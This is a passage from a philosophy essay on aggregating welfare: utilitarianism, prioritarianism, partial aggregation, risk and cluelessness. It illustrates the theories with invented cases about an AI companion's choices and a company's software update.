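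The theorem does not set the weights a and b. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This premise makes sense only if welfare levels are comparable between people.

### Whether the theorem is about welfare

The numbers r and d come from rankings of gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem does not show that they measure amounts of welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which one person has 10 and the other has 0. Total welfare is the same, but the sum of utilities is 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. The theorem would then support prioritarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) summarise Sen's verdict as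 being that neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's other main theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism proper.

Utilitarians can close the gap with Bernoulli's hypothesis that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. A coin toss between 20 and 80 would then be as good for Ruth as a certain 50. Many people would take the 50, but the hypothesis implies that this choice is no better for them. If caution about welfare is reasonable, the argument supports prioritarianism instead. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, explain that if a prospect's value for someone is the expected value of a concave function of her welfare, the theorem's other premises and impartiality yield prioritarianism with that same function. The theorem therefore links the right attitude to risk in one life with the right attitude to inequality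 between lives, which is valuable even if it does not establish utilitarianism.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest a defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis. They argue that impartiality requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that risk neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This reason for neutrality is fairly weak, because a cautious person does not think that gains and losses of welfare are symmetrical, and the argument does not show that she is wrong.

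Greaves gives a more ambitious reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, comparing welfare to the size of a cube. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume. She tentatively argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi was free to use gambles to fix its scale, and Sen's question of whether utility measures welfare has no definite answer. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, had already conceded that another reply, from Broome and Risse, drew on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He did not think it settled the matter.

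If Greaves is right, prioritarians also have a problem. They give extra weight to the worse off, but that weight is extra only relative to some scale of welfare. If we can choose the scale, we could define the logarithms as people's welfare and call the logarithmic rule utilitarian. Prioritarians answer that a measure of welfare has to be plausible in its own right, before anyone uses it to rank outcomes. *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves 2015) notes that many of them have instead restated their view in terms of utilities from gambles, which Greaves considers an entirely different theory.

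Sen's objection matters in practice for an artificial companion, even if Greaves is right about the word. Designers will probably get their figures from questionnaires and health records rather than from choices between gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding such figures. If designers did ask about gambles, they might find that utility rises more slowly than their questionnaire scores. They should then add something closer to the square roots of those scores.

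### One person's loss and another's gain

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to adding up different people's welfare at all. A sensible person puts up with an hour at the dentist for the sake of better years later. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and so ignore that people are separate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick added that when one person suffers for the sake of others, no larger social being enjoys the benefit, and the person who suffers has only her own life. If Ruth's companion keeps silent because that gives the higher total, Ruth goes without ten points so that Daniel and Maria can keep fourteen, and nothing they enjoy compensates her.

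Utilitarians can add up welfare without imagining society as a person. Harsanyi wanted moral judgements to depend only on what is good for individuals, with no separate interests of a "superindividual state", and his argument still concludes that individuals' welfare should be summed. Utilitarians can say that they count each person's loss, whether Daniel's or Maria's, because it is bad for that person. This rebuts the charge that they forget whose welfare it is, but Ruth could accept this and still ask why she should be the one to lose out.

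Prioritarians can tell her that her ten points counted for more. But they also add people's scores together, and she still loses when each score is replaced by its square root. Nozick's own solution was to give people rights that limit what others may do to them for the greater good, but no welfarist can accept such rights as a basic principle.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler tries to rank outcomes by welfare alone while respecting the separateness of persons. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, he starts from what each individual gains or loses between two outcomes, and argues that this leads to the Pareto and anonymity principles and, plausibly, a preference for equalising transfers. In a related approach, he gives each person a claim to whichever outcome is better for her, and when two people's claims conflict, the stronger one prevails. If they have equal amounts at stake, the worse-off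 person plausibly has the stronger claim.

In the choice between silence and persuading, Ruth has more at stake than Daniel or Maria and is also the worst off. Her claim is therefore stronger than either of theirs, and silence has the higher total only because their two losses together exceed hers. Smaller claims can always be added together in this way under total welfare and priority, but under leximin the claims of better-off people never outweigh hers.

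### Taking the user's side

Under anonymity, a companion cannot favour Ruth for being its user. A companion that follows priority or leximin helps her because she is badly off, and would help her just as much if it belonged to Daniel. Many customers would want a companion to be more partial to its user.

Designers could make a companion partial by multiplying its user's welfare by some number greater than 1. Philosophers call the resulting ranking agent-relative, because what counts as best depends on who is choosing. If each companion counts its own user's welfare double, Ruth's and Daniel's could agree on every fact and still recommend different options. Ruth's would favour persuading, with 246 points against 240 for each of the other options. Daniel's would favour silence, with 280 against 270 for persuading and 245 for telling.

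People usually accept that friends may favour each other. One common justification is that constant impartiality would leave a person little room for her own relationships and projects. This justification does not obviously apply to a machine. If a companion has no welfare, impartiality cannot make it worse off. Ruth may well be happier with a companion that favours her, but her welfare figures already include that benefit.

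A more promising justification is that an impartial system can work better with partial agents in it. A defence lawyer argues only for her client, and the court may reach fairer verdicts because each side has such an advocate. Similarly, a companion has far more information about its user than about anyone else, and people may confide only in a companion they trust to take their side. A consequentialist can accept this if she judges the whole arrangement impartially. The right amount of partiality is then whatever works best for everyone the companions affect, which may be much less than customers would pay for.

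But a court has a judge, and both sides have a lawyer. Maria has no companion, so if Ruth's and Daniel's companions arranged the extra visits between them, neither would give extra weight to her time. If richer people could buy better companions, partiality would also tend to move welfare away from those who have least. A prioritarian should worry about this even more than a utilitarian. Designers could limit the problem by allowing partiality only when little is at stake for outsiders.

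Partiality can also produce the opposite of what a customer expects. If the companion multiplies Ruth's welfare by more than 3.2, the best option is to break her confidence and tell Daniel, because her own welfare figure is highest under that option. People who ask for a companion on their side may mean one that does what they ask, and extra weight on their welfare does not guarantee that.

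## Small benefits to many people against grave harm to a few

The gain in Ruth's case is 10 points and the losses are 6 and 8, so everyone has a similar amount at stake. When a company updates a companion with many users, the amounts can be far less equal. Suppose a companion asks each of its 1,000,000 users every evening whether they have taken their medicine. Most find the question a nuisance, and the company is thinking of removing it. If it did, 999,500 users would each gain 0.1 points of welfare over the next year. The other 500 would miss doses, become seriously ill and lose 60 points each.

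The gains come to 99,950 points and the losses to 30,000, so removing the question raises total welfare by 69,950. A utilitarian who accepts these invented figures has to approve of the update.

### Priority and the number of users

A prioritarian can reject the update, but only if she counts a point lost by one of the 500 more than about 3.3 times as much as a point gained by anyone else (99,950 divided by 30,000). Suppose everyone starts at 70, so that the victims fall to 10. If she takes square roots of welfare, each point they lose counts about 1.5 times as much on average, and if she takes logarithms, about 2.3 times, so she would still favour the update in both cases. If she uses a steeper rule that scores each person's welfare w as −1/w, each point they lose counts 7 times as much on average, and she would reject the update.

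But even the steeper rule favours the update again if about 2.1 million people gain 0.1 points each and there are still only 500 victims. With a weight of 100, it would take 30 million people. The additional users must only gain. If one user in 2,000 becomes ill however many people use the companion, gains and losses grow in proportion and the verdict stays the same.

If a theory gives the interests of the worst off only finite weight, enough trivial gains to other people outweigh any harm to a few. Theories with this feature are called fully aggregative. Leximin avoids this result only by giving the worst off unlimited priority.

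### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that the number of people saved matters in itself. In his main example, you have a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. As Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2021) explains, Taurek thought you may save the five but do not have to. He would have tossed a coin to show equal concern for all six people by giving each the same chance.

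*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates one of Taurek's arguments, which starts from a choice between saving X's life and saving Y's arm. If Y were choosing, he could permissibly save his own arm. Taurek inferred that a stranger making the same choice cannot have a duty to save X's life either. The obvious reply is that Y would lose an arm by saving X, while the stranger would lose nothing. Taurek rejected this reply, but it seems right. People may favour themselves to some extent because they have their own lives to lead, and this reason does not apply to a stranger with no arm at stake or to a company choosing between its users.

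A welfarist who accepts the Pareto and anonymity conditions must reject Taurek's view, even if she never adds up people's welfare. Saving Ann and Bob is better than saving Ann alone, because Bob gains and nobody loses. Saving Ann alone is as good as saving Carl alone, because only the names differ. So saving Ann and Bob is better than saving Carl alone. To avoid this conclusion, Taurek would have to deny that outcomes can be better or worse from an impartial point of view.

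### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding up small benefits. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if they wait.

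Scanlon thought they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, moral principles have to be justifiable to each person individually, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that some Harvard philosophers might free him at once, but doubted that most people would. Still, the alternative of adding up everyone's claims is hard to accept. The philosopher Hart points out that if every claim counts toward the total, Jones could have to wait even if each viewer stood to suffer only a fleeting itch.

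The company's update has the same structure. A user who wants the question removed has 0.1 points at stake, and a victim has 60.

### Speed limits and headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation even when the harm is death. He argues that there is some finite number of minor headaches that would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent them, and that most people already accept something very similar. His example is a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States, which would almost certainly save many lives a year but inconvenience drivers. Few people think the government has a duty to impose it, and anyone who does has to explain why the limit should not be 40 or 30.

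Norcross looks for a morally important difference between allowing higher speed limits and sacrificing a life to cure headaches. One possible difference is that nobody can tell which road victims would have lived under a lower limit. But a governor who bombed a city to kill the unknown survivors of a disaster would be no better than one who learned their names first. Another is that drivers accept the danger of the roads, but children and people who die from exhaust fumes do not. A third is that the government perhaps only lets people die, whereas curing the headaches involves killing someone. Norcross replies with the case of Fred, who can prevent a town's headaches only if he catches a train, and passes a drowning baby on his way to the station. Leaving the baby to drown seems just as shocking as killing someone to cure the headaches, though Fred would not be killing her.

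The comparison is weaker than it looks, because faster roads, besides being convenient, get patients to hospital and let people reach jobs they would otherwise lose. Someone could support the present speed limits for those reasons and still refuse to trade a life for convenience alone. Norcross could fairly ask whether that person would also want a much lower limit on a road that carried only holiday traffic.

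*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a further argument, based on small risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because on average five of them would die. It is also better for all five million to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day, since most people would take such a risk to avoid the headache. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Opponents can question the comparison between risks and headaches, which assumes that what each person would accept beforehand settles what is better overall.

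### Relevant claims

Many people would rescue Jones and yet believe that numbers sometimes matter. Partial aggregation is the view that claims may be added up only when each is serious enough compared with the gravest competing claim. Frances Kamm endorsed a view of this type in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five parts:

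1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain, and the worse off she would be without that gain.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

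The fourth part needs a standard for "strong enough". Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes imagining yourself in the place of the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for yourself as morality permits and as little for strangers as it requires. The weaker claim is relevant if you could then put it first. Someone may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia even if a stranger will die as a result, but he may not do so to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

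No user could decently insist on being spared a mild nuisance if a stranger would lose 60 points as a result. The 999,500 small claims are therefore irrelevant, and would be even if a billion more users had them. Only the 500 large claims count, so the company should keep the question. In Ruth's case, all the claims are close enough in size to be relevant, so a partial aggregationist adds them up, giving Ruth's claim some extra weight because she is worse off.

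Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, a sample he acknowledges was unrepresentative. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought that both could. He also cites Oregon, where officials in 1990 ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness and outraged the public by recommending that tooth capping be put ahead of treatment for appendicitis. Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying rather than to any principle about relevant claims, but Voorhoeve's test is a way of extending compassion to each person in turn.

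Partial aggregationists have trouble with the cut-off. Suppose a gain of 20 points is the smallest that is relevant to a loss of 60. If users stood to gain 19.9 points each, a million of them would count for nothing against the 500. At 20 points, 1,501 of them would outweigh the 500, setting aside any extra weight for the worse off. Partial aggregationists could instead give claims gradually less weight as they get smaller, but the weight would still have to reach exactly zero somewhere above 0.1 points.

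### A chain of smaller harms

Norcross argues that people who let a grave harm outweigh any number of trivial ones have to give up something more plausible. It seems worse for 1,250 people to lose 30 points each than for the 500 users to lose 60 each, and worse again for 3,125 people to lose 15. If every step halves the loss and multiplies the number of people by 2.5, then after nine steps 1.9 million people lose about 0.12 points each. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the last stage is worse than the first. Norcross's own chain runs from death through mutilation, broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches.

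One can break the chain by claiming that some harm is worse than any number of slightly lesser harms. Norcross thinks death is the most likely candidate. He then asks whether anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

A partial aggregationist accepts every step, because neighbouring harms are always relevant to each other, but she rejects the conclusion, so her ranking of the harms is circular. Norcross illustrates the problem with a driver who has to send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks. The first track would kill one person, the second would break a million people's legs, and the third would give ten billion people headaches. If the ranking is circular, then whichever track he chooses, another would have been better. Norcross finds it easier to give up the intuition about headaches than to accept this.

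Voorhoeve avoids the deadlock by comparing each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it across all the options. The headaches are irrelevant next to a death, so they are not counted. The driver should then prevent the million broken legs, provided that together they outweigh one death.

This solution makes the verdict depend on which options are available. In Voorhoeve's example, you can save a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, so you should save the fingers. Now suppose you could instead save one person from death. Losing a finger is irrelevant to a death, so the fingers no longer count, and you should save the thousand from paraplegia. This change does not help the dying person, and critics including Norcross and Derek Parfit consider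 it absurd.

Voorhoeve replies that a promise can likewise change what you may do even when you do not keep it. If you have a spare room, you may decline to take in an asylum seeker because it would disrupt your life. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised him that he could. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may explain to your friend that you are giving it to the asylum seeker.

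The reply shows that such patterns are not always irrational, but it offers little to a welfarist. The dying person's welfare is the same whether you save the legs of a thousand people or the fingers of a billion, so his presence gives no obvious reason to change a ranking based on welfare alone. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, also argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that circular choices create. In a company, anyone who could add an option to the list could use it to defeat another option, even without wanting the new one.

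### A million permitted choices

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, noticed a conflict between two common opinions. One is that it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life. The other is that it is acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. Anyone who keeps curing headaches this way will probably cause a death.

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) develops a related argument into a general case against partial aggregation. Suppose you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-N chance that someone else dies, where N is enormous. Partial aggregationists agree that you should, since people routinely accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive out to buy aspirin for others. If one snap would cure N headaches but certainly kill one person, they say you must not. Now suppose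 you walk down a corridor with N buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives another person one of the N tickets in a lottery whose winner dies. On their view, you may press each button, because doing so is like the first snap, but you may not bring about the result of pressing them all, because that is like the second.

Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose that partial aggregation favours 20 arms over one life and 20 fingers over one arm, but one life over any number of fingers. You face three choices between different groups of people:

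| Day | You save | You could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Partial aggregation requires each of these choices. By Thursday you have saved half as many lives, half as many arms and half as many fingers as you could have.

Wu defends partial aggregation by arguing that, on many views, sensible choices can add up badly. Someone may have no preference between coffee and tea, even if one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday she chooses tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday she chooses coffee over tea plus a dollar. Neither choice is a mistake, but the opposite choices would have given her the same two drinks and two dollars. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, similarly accepts that combining several choices can turn the losing side into the winning side,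 but denies that this is devastating.

These replies are reasonable for someone who faces her choices one at a time. Most software companies, however, can see the whole series in advance and choose it as a package, so the replies offer them less reassurance.

### One update and a million conversations

If the company left the decision to each copy of the companion, every copy would face the choice posed by one of Horton's buttons. Skipping the question would very probably spare the user a 0.1-point nuisance, but it would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of harming the user by 60 points. If a partial aggregationist considers that risk small enough to take for a small benefit, she will let each copy skip the question. All the copies run the same program, so they will all skip it, and about 500 people will become ill. Yet she will refuse to approve the same policy as a single update.

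A utilitarian reaches the same answer either way. The average gain per user is 0.09995 and the average loss is 0.03, so the net gain is 0.06995 per user, or 69,950 for a million users. This consistency is an advantage of full aggregation. A partial aggregationist can also be consistent if she insists that the company's view is correct, since nobody can choose how one copy behaves without choosing how they all behave. But she then has to forbid each copy a risk that she would allow a human carer to take.

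The harm is also hard to see from inside a conversation. Of every 2,000 copies, 1,999 will never talk to a user who is harmed, and a trial of the update with 1,000 users has a 61% chance of including no such user. A human carer who dropped the question would harm at most the few people in her care, and she would find out. When software drops it, every copy does so at once, so some users will certainly be harmed, though no single copy is likely to see it.

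Software also offers options that Jones's rescuers did not have. Suppose the company can identify 20,000 users who may depend on the question, including 450 of the 500, and keep asking only them. The update then harms 50 people instead of 500, and total welfare rises by 94,995 instead of 69,950. Utilitarians and prioritarians should prefer this version. A partial aggregationist will also prefer it, but will still object on behalf of the remaining 50.

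Her objection can become too strong. With a billion users, almost any change to a program will contribute to someone's serious injury, for example because he was looking at the new screen while crossing a road. A company that refused to let small benefits count could hardly change anything. Hausman raises a similar objection about public health systems, which treat minor ailments while people die of serious ones. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments occasionally turn into grave ones, so some of the claims to treatment are serious. The same may be true of software. If the evening question annoys some users so much that they switch off a companion that would have called an ambulance, they too have a great deal to lose.

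### Driverless cars

Debates about driverless cars usually concern a different conflict, in which everyone's life is at stake. For example, a car's brakes fail, and it can either hit ten pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Every claim is relevant here, so partial aggregationists join utilitarians in favouring the ten. Taurek would not require the car to swerve. Others object to swerving without disputing that numbers count. They argue that a car should give special protection to the person who bought it, or that swerving kills someone who was otherwise safe.

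In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) used six online surveys to ask Americans about such cases. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, and approval of the sacrifice rose with the number of people it would save. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that minimise deaths, but would themselves rather have one that protects its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

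A consequentialist has to consider these preferences when she judges a policy. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year per million cars, driverless cars that protect their passengers kill 20, and driverless cars that always minimise deaths kill 19. If 60% of drivers would buy the protective car and only 20% the other, selling the protective car leads to 52 deaths a year per million cars and selling the other to about 84. The protective car has the worse collision policy but saves more lives because more people give up driving. These figures are invented, and the real difference may be much smaller. People in 2016 were answering questions about a car they could not yet buy, and someone who hails a driverless taxi does not choose its collision policy.

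Collisions that force a choice between lives are rare, but a car has to choose a speed on every trip. If a company slowed its whole fleet slightly, each passenger would arrive a minute later and the change would prevent a few deaths a year. This is the same trade-off as in Norcross's speed limit example, except that one company can set the speed for every car in its fleet with a single update. A utilitarian will accept some deaths to save enough minutes. A partial aggregationist who rejects that trade has to keep slowing the cars down unless they can find passengers for whom the minute matters a great deal.

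## Uncertain consequences

Ruth's figure of 40 under silence is an average of two very different years. She has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a serious fall, which would put her welfare at 60, since she also keeps her secret. She has a 40 per cent chance of breaking a hip, which would put it at 10. Her expected welfare is each possible level multiplied by its probability, added up:

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40

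To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the figures for persuading and telling are certain, and that Daniel and Maria stay at 80 under silence whether or not Ruth falls. The second assumption favors silence, because Daniel would probably be worse off if his mother broke her hip. If her fall lowered his and Maria's combined welfare by more than 10 points, the expected total for silence would drop from 200 to below the 196 for persuading.

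With that simplification, let p be the chance of a serious fall. The expected total for silence is 220 − 50p, which is lower than 196 when p is above 48 per cent. The companion's estimate of 40 per cent is not far below that threshold, and a few months of one woman's falls are too little evidence to distinguish a 40 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk.

Some consequentialists judge a choice right or wrong by the outcome it actually leads to, whatever the probabilities were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view factualism. If Ruth gets through the year unhurt, staying silent was right, however reckless it looked. But factualists still need a method for choosing in advance, and that method may sometimes be to maximise expected value. The dispute makes little difference to designers, who have to decide before anyone knows what will happen.

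### Judging prospects or outcomes

Utilitarians get the same total whether they first average over the possible outcomes and then add up people's welfare, or add first and then average. The order matters for prioritarians, because they also apply a function such as the square root to welfare. An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected welfare and gives extra weight to people for whom it is low. An ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to people who are badly off in each possible outcome, and then averages over the outcomes.

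| Rule | Silence | Persuading | Risk of a fall above which persuading wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 200 | 196 | 48% |
| Square roots, ex ante | 24.21 | 24.16 | 41% |
| Square roots, ex post | 23.80 | 24.16 | 32% |

Ex ante, Ruth counts as someone at 40. Ex post, she contributes 0.6 × √60 + 0.4 × √10 = 5.91, about the same as someone certain to be at 35, because the possible year at 10 gets so much weight. At a 40 per cent risk, this changes the verdict from staying silent to persuading.

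### Diamond's coin

A program can either give Carlie a welfare of 80 and Dave 20, or toss a coin to decide who gets the 80 and who gets the 20. Expected total welfare is 100 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the coin toss seems better because it gives Dave a fair chance. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this kind of case against Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare.

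Ex post prioritarians cannot agree with Diamond, because however the coin lands, one person has 80 and the other 20. Ex ante prioritarians can, because with the coin each person expects 50, and the square roots add up to 14.14 instead of 13.42.

A utilitarian can reply that if Dave would resent having no chance, his resentment already lowers his welfare figure. She can also point out that once the coin has landed in Carlie's favour, the program again faces a choice between 80 for Carlie for certain and a coin toss. If it compares only present prospects, it should toss again, and it will never stop. To stop, it has to take into account that Dave has already had his chance, which is not a consequence of anything it can still do.

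The objection still has a practical lesson that is easy to apply, which is that programs should break ties at random. A nurse with a spare hour and two equally needy patients will probably favour one today and the other tomorrow, but a program that breaks ties by patient number favours the same person every time, in every hospital that uses it. Random tie-breaking usually has no downside, so even a utilitarian who sees no value in it has no reason to oppose it.

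### When everyone's prospects get worse

Ex post priority also faces a serious objection, because it can favour an option that gives everyone lower expected welfare, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. If it values welfare by its square root, it ranks 46 each for Carlie and Dave above the coin toss, although the toss gives each of them an expected 50.

The same thing happens when only one person is involved, so it cannot be defended simply as a way to avoid inequality. Suppose silence affected only Ruth, and the companion could instead guarantee her a welfare of 36. Ex post priority favours the guaranteed 36, because the gamble counts as only 35. Her expected welfare falls by 4 points and nobody gains. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that a case like this exists for every function that gives priority to the worse off.

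An ex post prioritarian can reply that if caution about one's own welfare is reasonable, the certain 36 may be better for Ruth. But this defence works only if the priority given to the worse off matches reasonable caution within a single life.

Ex ante priority satisfies the Pareto principle but has a different problem. It ranks the coin toss above 49 each for Carlie and Dave. Yet the toss is certain to leave one at 80 and the other at 20, and a prioritarian who uses square roots ranks that result below 49 each. She would be choosing the toss knowing that she will consider its result worse however the coin lands. According to the encyclopedia, no prioritarian rule avoids both problems, as long as higher expected welfare makes a prospect better for a person.

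Gustafsson adds that ex ante priority violates a version of the Pareto principle in a series of choices. Suppose a fair coin picks Carlie or Dave. The program can then leave both at a welfare of 50, or give 80 to the person picked and 26 to the other. Nothing is uncertain after the toss, so a program that maximizes the sum of the square roots of their welfare leaves both at 50. But if it had planned to take the unequal option, each person's expected welfare before the toss would have been 53 rather than 50.

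The program could stick to the plan that looked best at the start. Gustafsson objects that privileging one past moment is arbitrary, and that the choice would no longer depend only on the consequences still available. A company might reply that the release date is the natural starting point because it fixes the policy then. That reply helps only until the next release, and it does not help when Carlie and Dave have companions from different companies, each with its own starting point.

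Another rule replaces each outcome with the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. When Ruth is the only person, this average is her expected welfare, so the rule ranks her gamble above a certain 39. If there are also two neighbours whose welfare is 80 whatever happens, and the levels are calculated using square roots, the rule ranks the certain 39 higher. Like weighting people by rank, this rule is therefore not separable.

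### A million users at equal risk

The company that wants to drop the evening question about medicine can make a similar appeal to prospects. If it cannot tell its users apart, each user faces the same 1-in-2,000 risk and expects to gain about 0.07 points. The company can argue that nobody has grounds to complain, because it offered everyone a favourable gamble.

But about 500 people will still become gravely ill. If the risks are independent, the number will almost certainly fall between 430 and 570. With everyone starting at 70, the views divide as follows:

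| View | Judging by prospects | Judging by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Approve | Approve |
| Priority with square roots or logarithms | Approve | Approve |
| Steeper priority (−1/w) | Approve | Reject |
| Leximin | Approve | Reject |
| Partial aggregation | Approve | Reject |

The defence from equal risk fails if the company can predict whom the update will harm. The company identified 20,000 users as likely to depend on the question, and 450 of them would become ill. Each of the 20,000 has a 2.25 per cent risk of illness and an expected loss of about 1.25 points, while everyone else has an expected gain of about 0.10, so the company can no longer say that the update improves everyone's prospects.

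Better prediction can also reverse an ex ante prioritarian's verdict without changing what happens to anyone. If she uses the steeper rule, she approves of the update when the company can identify only the 20,000, because their expected welfare is still close to 70. If the company could identify all 500, their expected welfare would be 10 and she would reject the update, so a company that wanted her approval would have a reason not to identify them.

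One reply is that the relevant probabilities are those the company's evidence supports, whether or not anyone has analyzed it. If its records show that some users take their medicine only when reminded, the risks were never equal. This is the better standard for an artificial companion because the companion often has the relevant information before anybody asks for it. Under this standard, the company also cannot defend its choice by saying the risks were equal when it could easily have kept the question for the people who need it.

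### Effects that nobody can foresee

A choice has effects long after the year that Ruth's table covers. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes someone who helps an old lady across the road and so delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay is enough to make it a different child. Everything that child and her descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

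G. E. Moore suggested, and J. J. C. Smart held, that an act's remote effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that they multiply with each generation. We also can't expect them to cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one point, their sum will on average be about 80 points away from zero, and the distance grows with the number of effects. She concludes that we can hardly ever be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

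Consequentialists seem able to deal with unforeseeable consequences by comparing the expected value of acts. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. If both stories deserve the same probability, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value.

James Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability if the evidence favours none of them. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much lower one, because red is one of many colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Statisticians rely on something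 like it when they interpret medical trials, and the stories about the dictator, unlike the possible colours, match each other exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between these simple cases and harder ones, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she allows.

In Greaves's harder cases, there are reasons on both sides that do not mirror each other. A charity that hands out bed nets saves children from malaria, which probably also changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this change is good and others that it is bad, with no agreed way to weigh them. One companion's decision about Ruth mostly raises the simple problem, but a policy for every companion raises the complex one. Families who can count on a report may visit less often, or they may visit more because they know when they are needed.

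One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence about Ruth supports every figure for a serious fall from 30 to 60 per cent. Silence has the higher expected total at 30 per cent (205 against 196) and persuading at 60 per cent (196 against 190). Telling, at 185, always loses to persuading. Greaves considers three ways to decide what is permissible:

- An option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the range. Silence and persuading are then both permissible.
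- An option is permissible only if no other option is better on any probability in the range. Nothing is then permissible, and the consequentialist faces a moral dilemma after all.
- If silence is best on some probabilities and persuading on others, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible.

Greaves finds the last of these the most promising account of why such choices are so uncomfortable. She also takes seriously the sceptical view that a rational person settles on a probability and acts on it. People choose jobs and degree courses on equally messy evidence without much anguish. Either way, the range is useful to designers because it rules out telling and shows which disagreement about facts matters.

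### The limits of computation

Even an agent with good probabilities may be unable to work out what to do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) starts with an easy case, in which the agent knows the value of each single action. The agent can then check the actions one at a time, and twice as many actions take about twice as long.

Plans are much harder, because actions can affect each other's results. If Ruth's companion could do any of ten things this month, such as booking a doctor or suggesting a rail, it would have 1,023 combinations to compare. Order matters too, since telling Ruth before telling Daniel differs from telling her afterwards. If the companion can do each thing at most once, there are 9,864,100 possible sequences, not counting the different ways people might react.

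A consequentialist agent also has to predict the results of its choices. Programs often represent causes and effects as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose links show which events make others more or less likely. Computing exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard. Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept, this means that any method that solves every case will become impractically slow as networks grow. Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard. When an agent has to act repeatedly on partial information for an unlimited period, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

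This conclusion is limited because the results concern the worst cases, and Stenseke grants that small problems and networks with a simple structure can be manageable. A companion has enough time to compare three options for Ruth. The shortcuts are less useful to the company with a million users. One known method gives fast approximations as long as no probability in the network is extreme, but the company needs to estimate extreme probabilities, such as a 1-in-2,000 chance of grave harm.

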